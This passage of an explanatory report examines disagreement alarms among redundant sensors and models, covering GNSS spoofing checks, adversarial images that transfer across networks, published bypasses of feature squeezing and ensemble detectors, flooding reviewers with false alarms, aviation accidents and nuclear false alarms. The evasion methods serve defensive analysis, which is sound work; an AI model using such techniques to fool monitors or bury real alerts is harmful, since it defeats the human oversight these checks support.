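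Methods that learn to recognise shared errors may work less well on unfamiliar data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Its ranking score was 0.82 on new claims from the data sets it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on data sets it had never seen. A truly new situation would differ from the training examples much more than those unseen data sets did.

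## Can disagreement expose a deliberate deception?

Disagreement can expose a deception that misleads some modules but not others, though it doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Someone who knows how the modules work can often find an input that misleads all of them in the same way.

Most of the research concerns a deceiver outside the system who feeds false input to honest modules. A module that gives false outputs on purpose is a separate problem. Honest modules can contradict a deceptive module only if they get the case right, and two modules that give the same false output don't set off the alarm.

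### Why an adversary is different from a stray balloon

The research balloon got three different scores because nothing about it pushed the modules toward the same answer. Someone who wants to get an armed drone past the station will look for a disguise that gets a low score from all three modules. Suppose only one disguise in 10,000 does this. A drone that looked odd by accident would almost never get three low scores, but an adversary who had copies of the modules and could test 1,000 disguises an hour would find a disguise that works in about ten hours on average.

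An adversary also chooses which cases the modules see, so a low joint failure rate on ordinary traffic does not protect against an attack. In the earlier example where hard tracks had a difficulty of 0.95, two modules failed together on 9% of all tracks. If an adversary sent only hard tracks, the same two modules would make a silent error 90% of the time.

An adversary without copies of the modules has to experiment on the live station, which is risky. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing* that defenders gain a lot if they can detect failed attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of making the modules disagree, the chance that 50 attempts all go unnoticed is about 0.5%.

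### Forged satellite signals and motion sensors

The alarm is most useful when the modules rely on different physical signals. A decoy might return as large a radar echo as a fighter but give off much less heat, so an infrared camera would contradict the radar. The station's three modules share a single radar, so the decoy would probably fool all of them.

Satellite navigation is a well-studied example. A receiver calculates its position from satellites' radio signals, and an attacker can spoof these signals by broadcasting stronger false ones. Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so spoofing doesn't affect them directly.

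In *Consumer Mass Market Accelerometers for GNSS Anti-Spoofing*, Lo, Chen and colleagues (2017) calculated a business jet's vertical acceleration during four landing approaches, first from the jet's GNSS positions and then from a smartphone's accelerometer, and compared the results. (GNSS is the general name for GPS and similar systems.) Wind, changes in thrust and the lowering of the landing gear jolt an aircraft in ways that someone forging satellite signals can't easily predict. If the signals are genuine, both sensors should register the same jolts.

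They used two tests. The first flagged an average difference between the two accelerations of more than about 0.4 m/s². The second flagged differences that varied too much, with a standard deviation above about 0.17 m/s² over eight readings. If the sensors' ordinary errors are as small as they assumed, each test wrongly flags a genuine signal about once in a billion times. A cautious alarm sounded only if both tests flagged repeatedly within five seconds. A sensitive alarm also sounded if the second test alone flagged often enough.

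Lo and colleagues simulated the deception without broadcasting a false signal, by replacing the satellite-based acceleration with values that three kinds of forger might produce. The last column shows how much of each approach the sensitive alarm sounded for.

| Satellite signal | Cautious alarm sounded | Sensitive alarm sounded | Share of the time (sensitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 of 4 approaches | 1 of 4 | 0–4% |
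| Forger assumes no vertical acceleration | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 29–49% |
| Forger copies it two seconds late | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 50–84% |
| Forger copies it half a second late | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 14–50% |

The sensitive alarm caught all 12 simulated attacks but also went off during one of the four genuine approaches. The cautious alarm had no false alarms but missed every attack by the best-informed forger. A forger who copied the motion two seconds late did worse than one who assumed there was no motion, probably because the delayed jolts added to the mismatch. Four approaches are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a billion.

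Brief dropouts in the satellite data caused the one false alarm. The two sensors disagreed, but no one had forged anything. An officer who sees such an alarm knows that something is wrong with one of the channels but still has to find out whether anyone caused it.

### Slow attacks and shared corrections

A forger who makes the reported position drift slowly is harder to catch. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible for a forger who knows the aircraft's acceleration accurately and almost immediately. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² is well below their first threshold and adds nothing to the variation that the second test measures, but after a minute it puts the position off by 180 metres. According to *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (2018), a forger who knew an aircraft's exact path might eventually cause hazardous errors without an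 alarm, although gusts and the autopilot's corrections make the path hard to know.

In *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025), engineers at the aerospace company Honeywell simulated attacks on a commercial system of this kind. The system met a 99% standard when the false position jumped by 0.3 nautical miles and when the false speed was off by 50 metres per second. In the hardest test, where the false signal drew away gradually, its success rate was 93%, below the standard. The tests measured detection and recovery, so they don't show how often the system would raise an alarm without an attack.

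Adding up small differences over a longer period makes slow attacks easier to detect. But Quartararo, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, shows that the longer a monitor adds them up, the more it depends on an accurate model of the sensors' ordinary errors. If the model is slightly wrong, the rates of detection and false alarms can differ greatly from those the designers intended.

The two channels may also not be fully independent. A position calculated from inertial sensors drifts, so navigation systems regularly correct it with satellite data. A forged satellite signal can therefore corrupt the inertial estimate that should help detect it. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes this effect on an aircraft's inertial reference system when it receives false positions. Lo and colleagues compared raw accelerations instead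 of positions to avoid this common cause of error.

### Forging every source at once

A smartphone can estimate its position from satellites, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and its internet address. In one demonstration in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) forged only the satellite signals. The network-based position contradicted the false one, but the phone hid the disagreement, as a vote would, by blending the two into a single estimate near the false position and passing that to its apps.

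In another demonstration, the researchers forged the satellite and Wi-Fi signals together and rerouted the phone's internet traffic to match the false location. A phone in Europe then reported its location as Hong Kong, and the attack got past apps that cross-check several sources. Comparing sources protects against an attacker who can manipulate only some of them.

Their proposed defence calculates many positions from different subsets of the available signals, then checks the positions against each other and the phone's motion sensors. It relies on some genuine signals getting through, which they consider almost certain because an attacker can hardly jam everything. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) tested a similar method at Jammertest, an event where the organisers broadcast real jamming and false satellite signals outdoors.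 The method improved the detection rate by 9% to 18% over two existing methods when 5% to 10% of attack-free intervals set off a false alarm, which is a lot for a phone that is on all day.

A published false-alarm rate also needs a matching detection rate. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a method that compares satellite and inertial data on phones. The method raised few false alarms, but the researchers behind it never tested it on a forged signal.

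### Altered images that mislead several models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. Xu and colleagues credit Christian Szegedy and others with first observing, in 2013, that alterations made for one neural network can also mislead another. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for a disagreement alarm because an attacker can develop the alterations on their own model, without access to the station's.

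Recent studies have measured transfer between two main designs of image network. Convolutional networks build their analysis from small neighbouring areas of an image, while vision transformers compare patches from all over it.

- In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), alterations made on one convolutional network misled unseen networks of both designs 90% to 98% of the time on average, depending on the starting network. Two of the three starting networks were ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the pair from *Arguing Machines*.
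- In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), alterations made on one transformer misled networks of both designs 94% of the time on average. No colour value in an image could change by more than 16 steps out of 255.
- In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, transfer rates were 91% to 93% between transformers and 72% to 82% between convolutional networks.

Mixing designs can still help. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that alterations made on a convolutional network misled a transformer much less often than the other way round. But an attacker who knows this will make the alterations on the transformer instead.

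These rates can overstate how often an attack would evade a disagreement alarm. An attack usually counts as a success if it causes any wrong label, even if the two networks give different wrong labels and so set off the alarm. With yes-or-no outputs, two wrong answers always match, so they can't set it off. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested printed-style patches that make a classifier miss a person in an image. Patches designed for convolutional networks worked on four transformers at rates from 40% to over 99%.

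An attacker who needs to succeed repeatedly also has a lower chance of success than the average transfer rate. At a transfer rate of 80%, the attacker has about a 33% chance of getting five altered images in a row past a second yes-or-no module, if the attempts are independent.

### Comparing a model's outputs on raw and simplified inputs

Xu and colleagues' method, feature squeezing, creates disagreement within a single model. The model classifies an image twice, once as it is and once after a program simplifies it. An ordinary photograph should get nearly the same answer both times, but simplifying a deceptive image may destroy its delicate alteration and change the answer.

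The method uses two main kinds of simplification. Reducing the number of colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The disagreement score adds up the differences between the model's probabilities for the raw image and for the simplified one. If the model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for the raw image but 0.2 and 0.8 for the simplified one, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If there are several simplified versions, the alarm uses the largest score.

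Against 11 kinds of attack, feature squeezing detected 98% of altered handwritten digits and 85% of altered photographs, with false alarms on about 5% of unaltered images. At these rates, if only one photograph in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of the alarms that had to be checked would be real.

All 11 attacks were by people who didn't know about the alarm. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested attacks designed with knowledge of it. They searched for alterations that misled the model on both the raw and simplified images, and for every image they tried, they found one that escaped detection. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the altered images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so a lower threshold would have helped little.

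He and colleagues also attacked a true ensemble, in which one network recognised all ten digits and the others specialised in groups of easily confused digits. Its designers expected that no attacker could mislead every network at once, so low agreement would expose an attack. For every digit tested, the researchers found an alteration that made the general network and all the relevant specialists agree on a wrong answer chosen at random. The alterations had to be 81% larger than for a single network, but they were still small.

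A third test combined three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, with an alarm if any of them fired. Fooling this combination required alterations 60% larger than for an unprotected network, but the alterations were still imperceptible. Combining weak defences made the attacker's job somewhat harder but didn't produce a strong defence, partly because an image altered to get past one detector also got past another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

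A later test showed that the attacker doesn't need to know about feature squeezing. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) had reported detection accuracy of 98.8% on digits and 87.5% on photographs against the best attacks known at the time. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, adjusted one of those attacks to search for images that the model got wrong by a wider margin. As the margin grew, the attack's success rate against the combined detector rose from 0% to 87% on digits and from 32% to 100% on photographs. Simplifying an image probably restores the model's right answer only if the image barely misled it in the first place.

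Researchers disagree somewhat about whether larger and more varied collections of defences would do better. *ATHENA* (2020) finds that two or three kinds of simplification are unlikely to stop every attack, but argues that many different ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. An attacker who knows all of them can still search for an image that gets past the whole collection. Rejectron's guarantee covers an informed attacker, but only for a batch of cases and under the assumptions described earlier.

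### One object that misleads several sensors

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) notes that this should make them harder to attack if nobody can mislead both sensors at once. The researchers challenged that assumption by 3D-printing an object with a shape optimised to keep a car's software from detecting it through either sensor. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the two would not go off, because both would indicate a clear road.

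The attack is possible because an object's shape affects both its appearance and how it reflects laser light. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes objects that mislead camera, lidar and radar together and can hide a vehicle from a system that combines all three. Sensors with different hardware can therefore still fail together because of the object itself. When choosing a second sensor, the station should consider what an adversary would have to change to mislead both. It is harder, though not impossible, to build a decoy that matches a fighter's heat and radar echo than one that matches only the echo.

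The same survey includes an attack that deceives the combined system by altering only the lidar data. An alarm that compared each sensor's detections before the system combined them might catch this attack, if the camera's software recognised the object.

### Provoking false alarms

An adversary can also try to make the modules disagree. This should be easier than making them agree on a wrong answer, because the adversary has to mislead only one of them. An altered image that fools one module but not the others can therefore be used to set off an alarm, even though it is useless for deceiving the system unnoticed.

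Suppose the station's officers can check 50 tracks a day and usually get 40 alarms. If an adversary releases 200 harmless balloons that make the modules disagree, the officers get 240 alarms. A real threat that also makes the modules disagree then has about a 21% chance of being checked, if the officers pick at random. If they raise the threshold to reduce the number of alarms, the threat may no longer set one off.

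The best evidence that flooding an alarm could hide a deception comes from computer security, where programs watch a network for signs of intrusion and alert an analyst. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes Stick, a tool that automated floods of alerts, and an FBI warning about it in March 2001, before its release. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) warns that attackers may use a flood to hide a real intrusion. So the method exists, but neither paper describes a break-in that succeeded this way. There seems to be no documented case of anyone flooding a disagreement alarm.

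Reviewers can be overloaded even without an attack. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security centre can receive 17,000 or more alerts a week, over half of them false. An adversary might only have to add alerts to a queue that is already too long.

An adversary could use a slower version of the same tactic by repeatedly setting off one kind of false alarm until the staff suppressed it, then sending a real threat that would trigger the same alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that measures to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules, so the gap could last. This kind of attack on a disagreement alarm is still hypothetical. A station could record each suppression with an expiry date and investigate the source of any sudden rise in one kind of alarm.

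## What happened when aircraft sensors and missile-warning systems disagreed?

Comparisons between redundant aircraft sensors have failed in several ways in service. Two frozen sensors have agreed, two altimeters have given different readings without setting off an alarm, and a correct alarm has left a crew unsure what was wrong. In missile warning, checks against other sources showed that American alarms in 1979 and 1980 were false. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 went no further because one officer didn't believe it.

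### Two frozen sensors that agreed

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the oncoming air at too large an angle to provide enough lift. The Airbus A320 measures this angle, called the angle of attack, with three small vanes on its fuselage. If the angle gets too large, the plane's computers intervene to prevent a stall.

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T took off from Perpignan, France, to check an A320's systems before the airline returned it to its owner. BEA's *Information Sheet I*, a synopsis by France's air-accident investigators, states that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving during level flight at about 32,000 feet. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly covering the sensors. Water got inside the sensors and froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigators' final report.

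The two vanes stuck at about 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal angles for cruising. According to findings from the final report, which James Albright reproduces on an aviation website, the monitoring system gave no warning because the sensors froze almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle.

A different comparison did detect that something was wrong. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another calculated it by subtracting the fuel used from the take-off weight. The two results diverged, and a small cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight). The crew didn't notice the message, and it didn't identify a frozen sensor as the cause.

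Later in the flight, the captain slowed the aircraft to test the stall protection. Airbus's programme for such flights specifies 14,000 feet for this test, but the crew did it at about 3,000. He waited for the computers to intervene, but they couldn't while the frozen sensors indicated a cruising angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and the investigators concluded from this that the third sensor was working.

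The captain applied full power and pushed the nose down. But the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged, and the flight-control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched off the automatic trim, and a message to trim by hand appeared, but no one did. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning, killing all seven people on board.

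The comparison between channels therefore failed twice. It missed two broken sensors that agreed with each other, and later, when the aircraft's violent movements caused a disagreement, it wrongly flagged the computers as broken.

### When the correct sensor loses the vote

Six years later, the same fault led an Airbus A321's computers to reject the one sensor that was right. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air-accident investigators, describes the flight, which left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. About eight minutes after take-off, sensors 1 and 2 froze in position at roughly 4.5 degrees.

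The A321's flight-control computers compare each sensor's angle with the average of all three and reject a channel that differs from it by more than a set threshold. If the two frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reads 1.5, the average is 3.5, so the frozen sensors are each one degree from it and the correct one is two degrees from it. Whenever two of the three sensors agree exactly, the other is twice as far from the average, whichever is right. The computers also use only channels 1 and 2 for later calculations while both are available, so the correct reading did not affect the stall protection even before they rejected it.

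The angle that triggers the protection gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster. During the climb, that angle dropped below the frozen value, so the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, they rejected the third sensor. The captain stopped the descent at 27,000 feet, but only by pulling the control stick more than halfway back and holding it there.

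The crew's handbook had no procedure for this situation. A fault message appeared for sensor 3. Technicians on the ground, reached by text message, suggested looking up the three angles and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew switched it off, saw no change and turned it back on. The technicians then looked at the angles and wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the aircraft began to descend, the crew switched off unit 2. The protection stopped, and they no longer had to pull on the stick. They landed safely.

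The vote and the fault message both identified the wrong sensor, and people found the real fault by looking at the angles themselves. An alarm at the radar station could mislead an officer in the same way if it showed only which module was in the minority.

Airbus then told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, made the procedure mandatory in December 2014. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) superseded that order and covered replacing the sensors.

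### Two altimeters and no comparison

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737-800, had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one showed −8 feet while the right one was correct, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

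The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally used the left altimeter. It would switch to the right one only if the left system detected its own error, but that system had classed its reading of −8 feet as valid. Comparing the two altimeters would have shown a difference of more than 1,000 feet while the aircraft was still above that height, but the switch-over didn't depend on such a comparison.

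The two altimeters fed different automatic systems, which then worked against each other. The autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The autopilot in use, which relied on the right altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its path to the runway. Together, these actions kept slowing the aircraft.

The captain's display showed the wrong height, while the first officer's showed the right one. The Board states that the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the wrong height, because neither their manuals nor their training covered it. They had other signs of trouble. The display showed the word "RETARD", the speed fell below the selected 144 knots, and at 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator began to flash. The pilots, who were still working through the landing checklist, reacted only when the stall warning went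 off at 460 feet.

The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward but was probably interrupted when the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, but by then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

The Board blamed several things besides the altimeter, including the crew's failure to monitor the speed and the air traffic controllers' instructions, which had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. In its final report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the Board called the accident a "convergence of circumstances". Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Board, classes it as an "automation surprise".

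In 2004, Boeing added a warning against using the autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing if the associated radio altimeter wasn't working. The warning was in a guide that crews and maintenance staff consult before a flight. After the accident, the Board asked whether the same rule should apply to faults that appear in flight. Boeing answered that an in-flight checklist has to start from a failure that crews can readily identify from an alert, and this fault hadn't produced an alert. It also argued that the second altimeter was there to take over if the first failed.

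Each answer depends on something detecting the failure. With only two altimeters, a disagreement alarm couldn't have shown which was wrong, but it could have warned the crew to stop using the autothrottle. According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, Boeing has since advised pilots against landing with the autopilot or autothrottle when the altimeters disagree.

The original Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness. It had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a program that could push the nose down used only one at a time. False readings from a single sensor triggered the program before the 2018 and 2019 crashes, which killed 346 people in total. Boeing's redesigned version compares the two sensors and doesn't act if their readings differ by too much.

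### Three airspeeds that failed within seconds

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals very likely blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 as it crossed the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes an alarm that went off and correctly stopped the automatic systems from using false speeds.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Each fed a separate computer that calculated a speed. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject both and switch to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error. They also switch to this mode if the speed they are using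 falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

A median of three speeds can tolerate one bad value but not two. If the probes give 275, 275 and 60 knots, the median is 275. If a second probe drops to 60, so does the median. The check for sudden drops can detect a fault that most or all of the probes share, because it compares each speed with the one before it. It would miss a speed that drifted slowly.

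On flight 447, the readings failed almost together:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:04 | The speed in channel 2 falls |
| 2:10:05 | Channel 1 has also fallen; the autopilot disconnects and the flight controls lose some protections |
| 2:10:07 | Channel 3 falls; the automatic thrust control and steering guidance soon drop out |
| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left display is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins |
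| about 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots had to take over without warning. One of them said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds later, but they didn't connect the problem with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet. It lost speed until it stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall.

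The BEA simulated what would have happened if the pilot had done nothing. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. So the loss of the autopilot didn't make a crash inevitable, although someone did need to correct the roll.

The information on the pilots' displays was hard to use. A seven-line screen listed the consequences of the lost speed readings, such as the systems that had switched off, and one pilot read the messages aloud in no clear order. The steering guidance, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display, disappeared when too few speed readings were valid and reappeared by itself when two agreed again. For ten seconds it was set to guide the pilots into a climb of 6,000 feet per minute.

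Another validity check silenced the stall warning when the crew most needed it. The system discarded angle-of-attack readings that were classed as invalid, and in the deep stall all three became invalid. The warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, with the angle above 40 degrees. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A disagreement alarm could fail in the same way if its designer excluded rejected modules from the comparison, because the alarm would stop when too few modules were left to disagree.

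### Satellites, radar and two kinds of evidence

The United States looks for confirmation of missile warnings from two physically different sources, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground-based radars detect the missile or its warheads later, from reflected radio waves. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce the radar echo of an approaching warhead.

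Checking a satellite's warning against radar protects against false alarms much better than checking it against a second satellite of the same type, because the same sunlight could mislead both satellites. But the check takes time, since radar can't detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour at most to reach its target, and *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) estimates that US leaders might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Some of that time would pass before radar could confirm or contradict the satellite's warning.

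Requiring both sources to agree also increases the risk of missing an attack. Suppose each source detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in only 0.01% of harmless situations, but both detect only about 90% of attacks. If officers also investigate every case in which only one source gives a warning, they will see 99.75% of attacks, but they will have to check about 2% of harmless situations. This second approach treats disagreement as an alarm, and it works only if the officers have time to investigate.

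Using different sensors also doesn't protect against faults in the computers and communication lines that carry their data. The two best-known American false alarms started there.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Several command centres saw the same attack, but their agreement was little evidence that it was real because their displays all depended on the same computer system. Officers contacted the sites that received data directly from the satellites and radars, and none had detected a missile. By then, the military had launched fighter aircraft as a precaution.

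Cross-checking resolved this alarm because the officers bypassed the faulty computers. If they had compared only one command centre's display with another's, the alarm would have seemed confirmed.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed chip in a device that sent NORAD's warnings to other command centres. The chip inserted the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically and didn't match those at other command centres, and NORAD's sensors showed no attack. The fault recurred three days later.

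In 1980, the displays disagreed with each other as well as with the sensors. Officers again identified the false alarm mainly by cross-checking, but they also had to use judgement to recognise that the changing numbers made no sense as an attack.

In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was relatively untested. Petrov decided it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missiles.

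Petrov relied on personal judgement rather than a second measurement. Soviet ground radars could check the satellite warning only after any real missiles had had time to rise above the horizon, which was too late for his decision. No missiles arrived, which confirmed that he was right. But his judgement could have been wrong, because a real attack might have started with a few missiles, and even a new system can give a correct warning.

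An alarm for unfamiliar situations might have helped Petrov, since the satellites were observing an unusual combination of sunlight and cloud. Two programs analysing the same infrared images might have disagreed, but they might also have made the same mistake.

### Would several AI systems make nuclear warning safer?

Higgins, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy organisation, suggests using several AI algorithms trained on different data so that bad data is less likely to cause a mistake. Higgins also recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems still work if the AI fails.

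Training on different data removes one common cause of failure but leaves others. All the algorithms could receive the same false satellite image, or test data like that fed into the warning system in 1979. Their training data may also differ less than it seems, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to rely on test launches, exercises and simulations, which could reflect the same beliefs about how an attack would begin. The proposal to check independent sources is stronger, since such checks exposed the American false alarms.

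Paul Scharre, who led a US Defense Department group that wrote policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the lack of data is a reason to keep AI out of nuclear command. In a January 2025 debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported, he argued that AI systems adapt badly to situations outside their training data, such as a nuclear crisis. He was particularly worried about a warning system that works well for years in peacetime, gains people's trust, and then fails in a crisis. Messmer also sees the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge.

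The argument about data doesn't depend on Scharre's general claim that AI can't respond flexibly to new conditions, which is too strong for today's models. Engineers can measure how often a set of modules raises false alarms in peacetime, because they know that no attack took place, but they can measure how often all the modules would miss a real attack only in simulations.

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who took the other side in the debate, argued that AI could process sensor data faster and so give people more time to decide. Neither side argued that AI should decide whether to launch. If several modules could compare satellite and radar data sooner than people can, officers would have longer to investigate a disagreement. But part of the delay would remain, because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

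In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) supports including AI in the modernisation of US nuclear command systems if doing so preserves meaningful human control and strategic stability. Hays quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, with a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Hays also warns that replacing analogue equipment with digital brings new vulnerabilities, including to cyberattack.

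Human control alone doesn't provide a second source of evidence. People were in charge in 1979, but their displays showed an attack that didn't exist. Messmer gives a more recent example from conventional weapons, the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. To overrule several AI modules, an officer needs sensor data that didn't pass through them and enough time to look at it.

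### What case reports leave out

Accidents leave much fuller records than disagreements that end without harm. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sensor disagreements lead to an accident. If investigators write up all 100 accidents but only 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, the record will contain 100 accidents and 495 harmless cases. A reader would conclude that about one disagreement in six ends in an accident, when the true figure is one in 100.

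The Board's chairman said that the Turkish Airlines aircraft had the same altimeter fault on two of its previous eight landings (DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash*). Both landings ended safely, and the public learned of them only because a later one ended in a crash.

When BEA investigated flight 447, it also studied 13 harmless cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s temporarily lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all 13 flights, and every crew later got it working again. Apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. These crews coped when the alarm returned control to them, so flight 447 alone could give a misleading picture of how crews respond.

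The 13 crews managed, but BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four hadn't identified the problem as unreliable airspeed at all. On two flights, someone re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. Nothing bad followed, so these silent errors would probably have gone unnoticed without the study.

Even these 13 flights aren't a fair sample, because BEA left out several other known cases for which it had too little information. The flight recorders didn't always store all three speeds, so investigators sometimes couldn't reconstruct the disagreement. A radar station could avoid this problem by saving every module's output for every track, including those that triggered no alarm.

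Silent errors that cause no harm are the hardest to count because no alarm or accident draws attention to them. Flight 888T flew for about 40 minutes with two frozen sensors, and the captain had proposed postponing or skipping the low-speed test. If the crew had landed without doing the test, the ice might have melted before anyone noticed the problem. After the A321 incident, BFU obtained analyses of airlines' flight data to find out how often sensors had frozen before, but the airlines had used different methods, and BFU didn't know all the details.

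Official reports can also be disputed. Wikipedia cites a 2020 *New York Times* investigation that claimed the Dutch report on flight 1951 left out or played down criticism of Boeing after pressure from the company and US safety officials. Missile-warning records are even harder to check because governments keep many of them secret.

These cases show that particular failures can happen, such as two faulty sensors outvoting a correct one, but not how often a disagreement alarm prevents harm. Estimating that would require counting all the disagreements, including those that a crew or warning officer resolved in a few seconds and never reported.

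## What happens when a flagged case reaches a human?

Most of the cases that an alarm sends to a person are ordinary, because unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a station tracks 100,000 objects, of which 100 are novel, and the alarm flags 60% of the novel tracks and 5% of the rest. The officers then receive 60 novel tracks and 4,995 ordinary ones, so only about 1.2% of the tracks they check are novel.

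Checking flagged tracks still finds 12 times as many novel ones as checking at random, since 5,055 random tracks would include about five. But an officer who checks 50 flagged tracks a day will see no novel tracks on more than half of days.

A higher threshold reduces the workload but misses more novel tracks. The table assumes that the disagreement scores of novel and ordinary tracks follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 60% and 5% in the example.

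| Ordinary tracks flagged | Tracks to check | Novel tracks caught | Novel tracks missed | Novel share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 112 | 12 | 88 | 11% |
| 1% | 1,032 | 33 | 67 | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5,055 | 60 | 40 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 20,065 | 85 | 15 | 0.4% |

Each additional novel track takes more checks to find than the last. Going from 1% to 5% takes about 150 more checks for each extra novel track, and going from 5% to 20% takes about 600. If each check takes five minutes, 600 checks take 50 hours. That may be worthwhile to find an armed drone but not to find a balloon.

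### Which cases should reviewers open first?

Officers with a fixed amount of review time can rank the tracks and check as many as time allows. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio simulated this kind of review to test whether ranking by disagreement puts a system's errors near the top of the queue. They kept the system's labels fixed and changed only the order of the cases.

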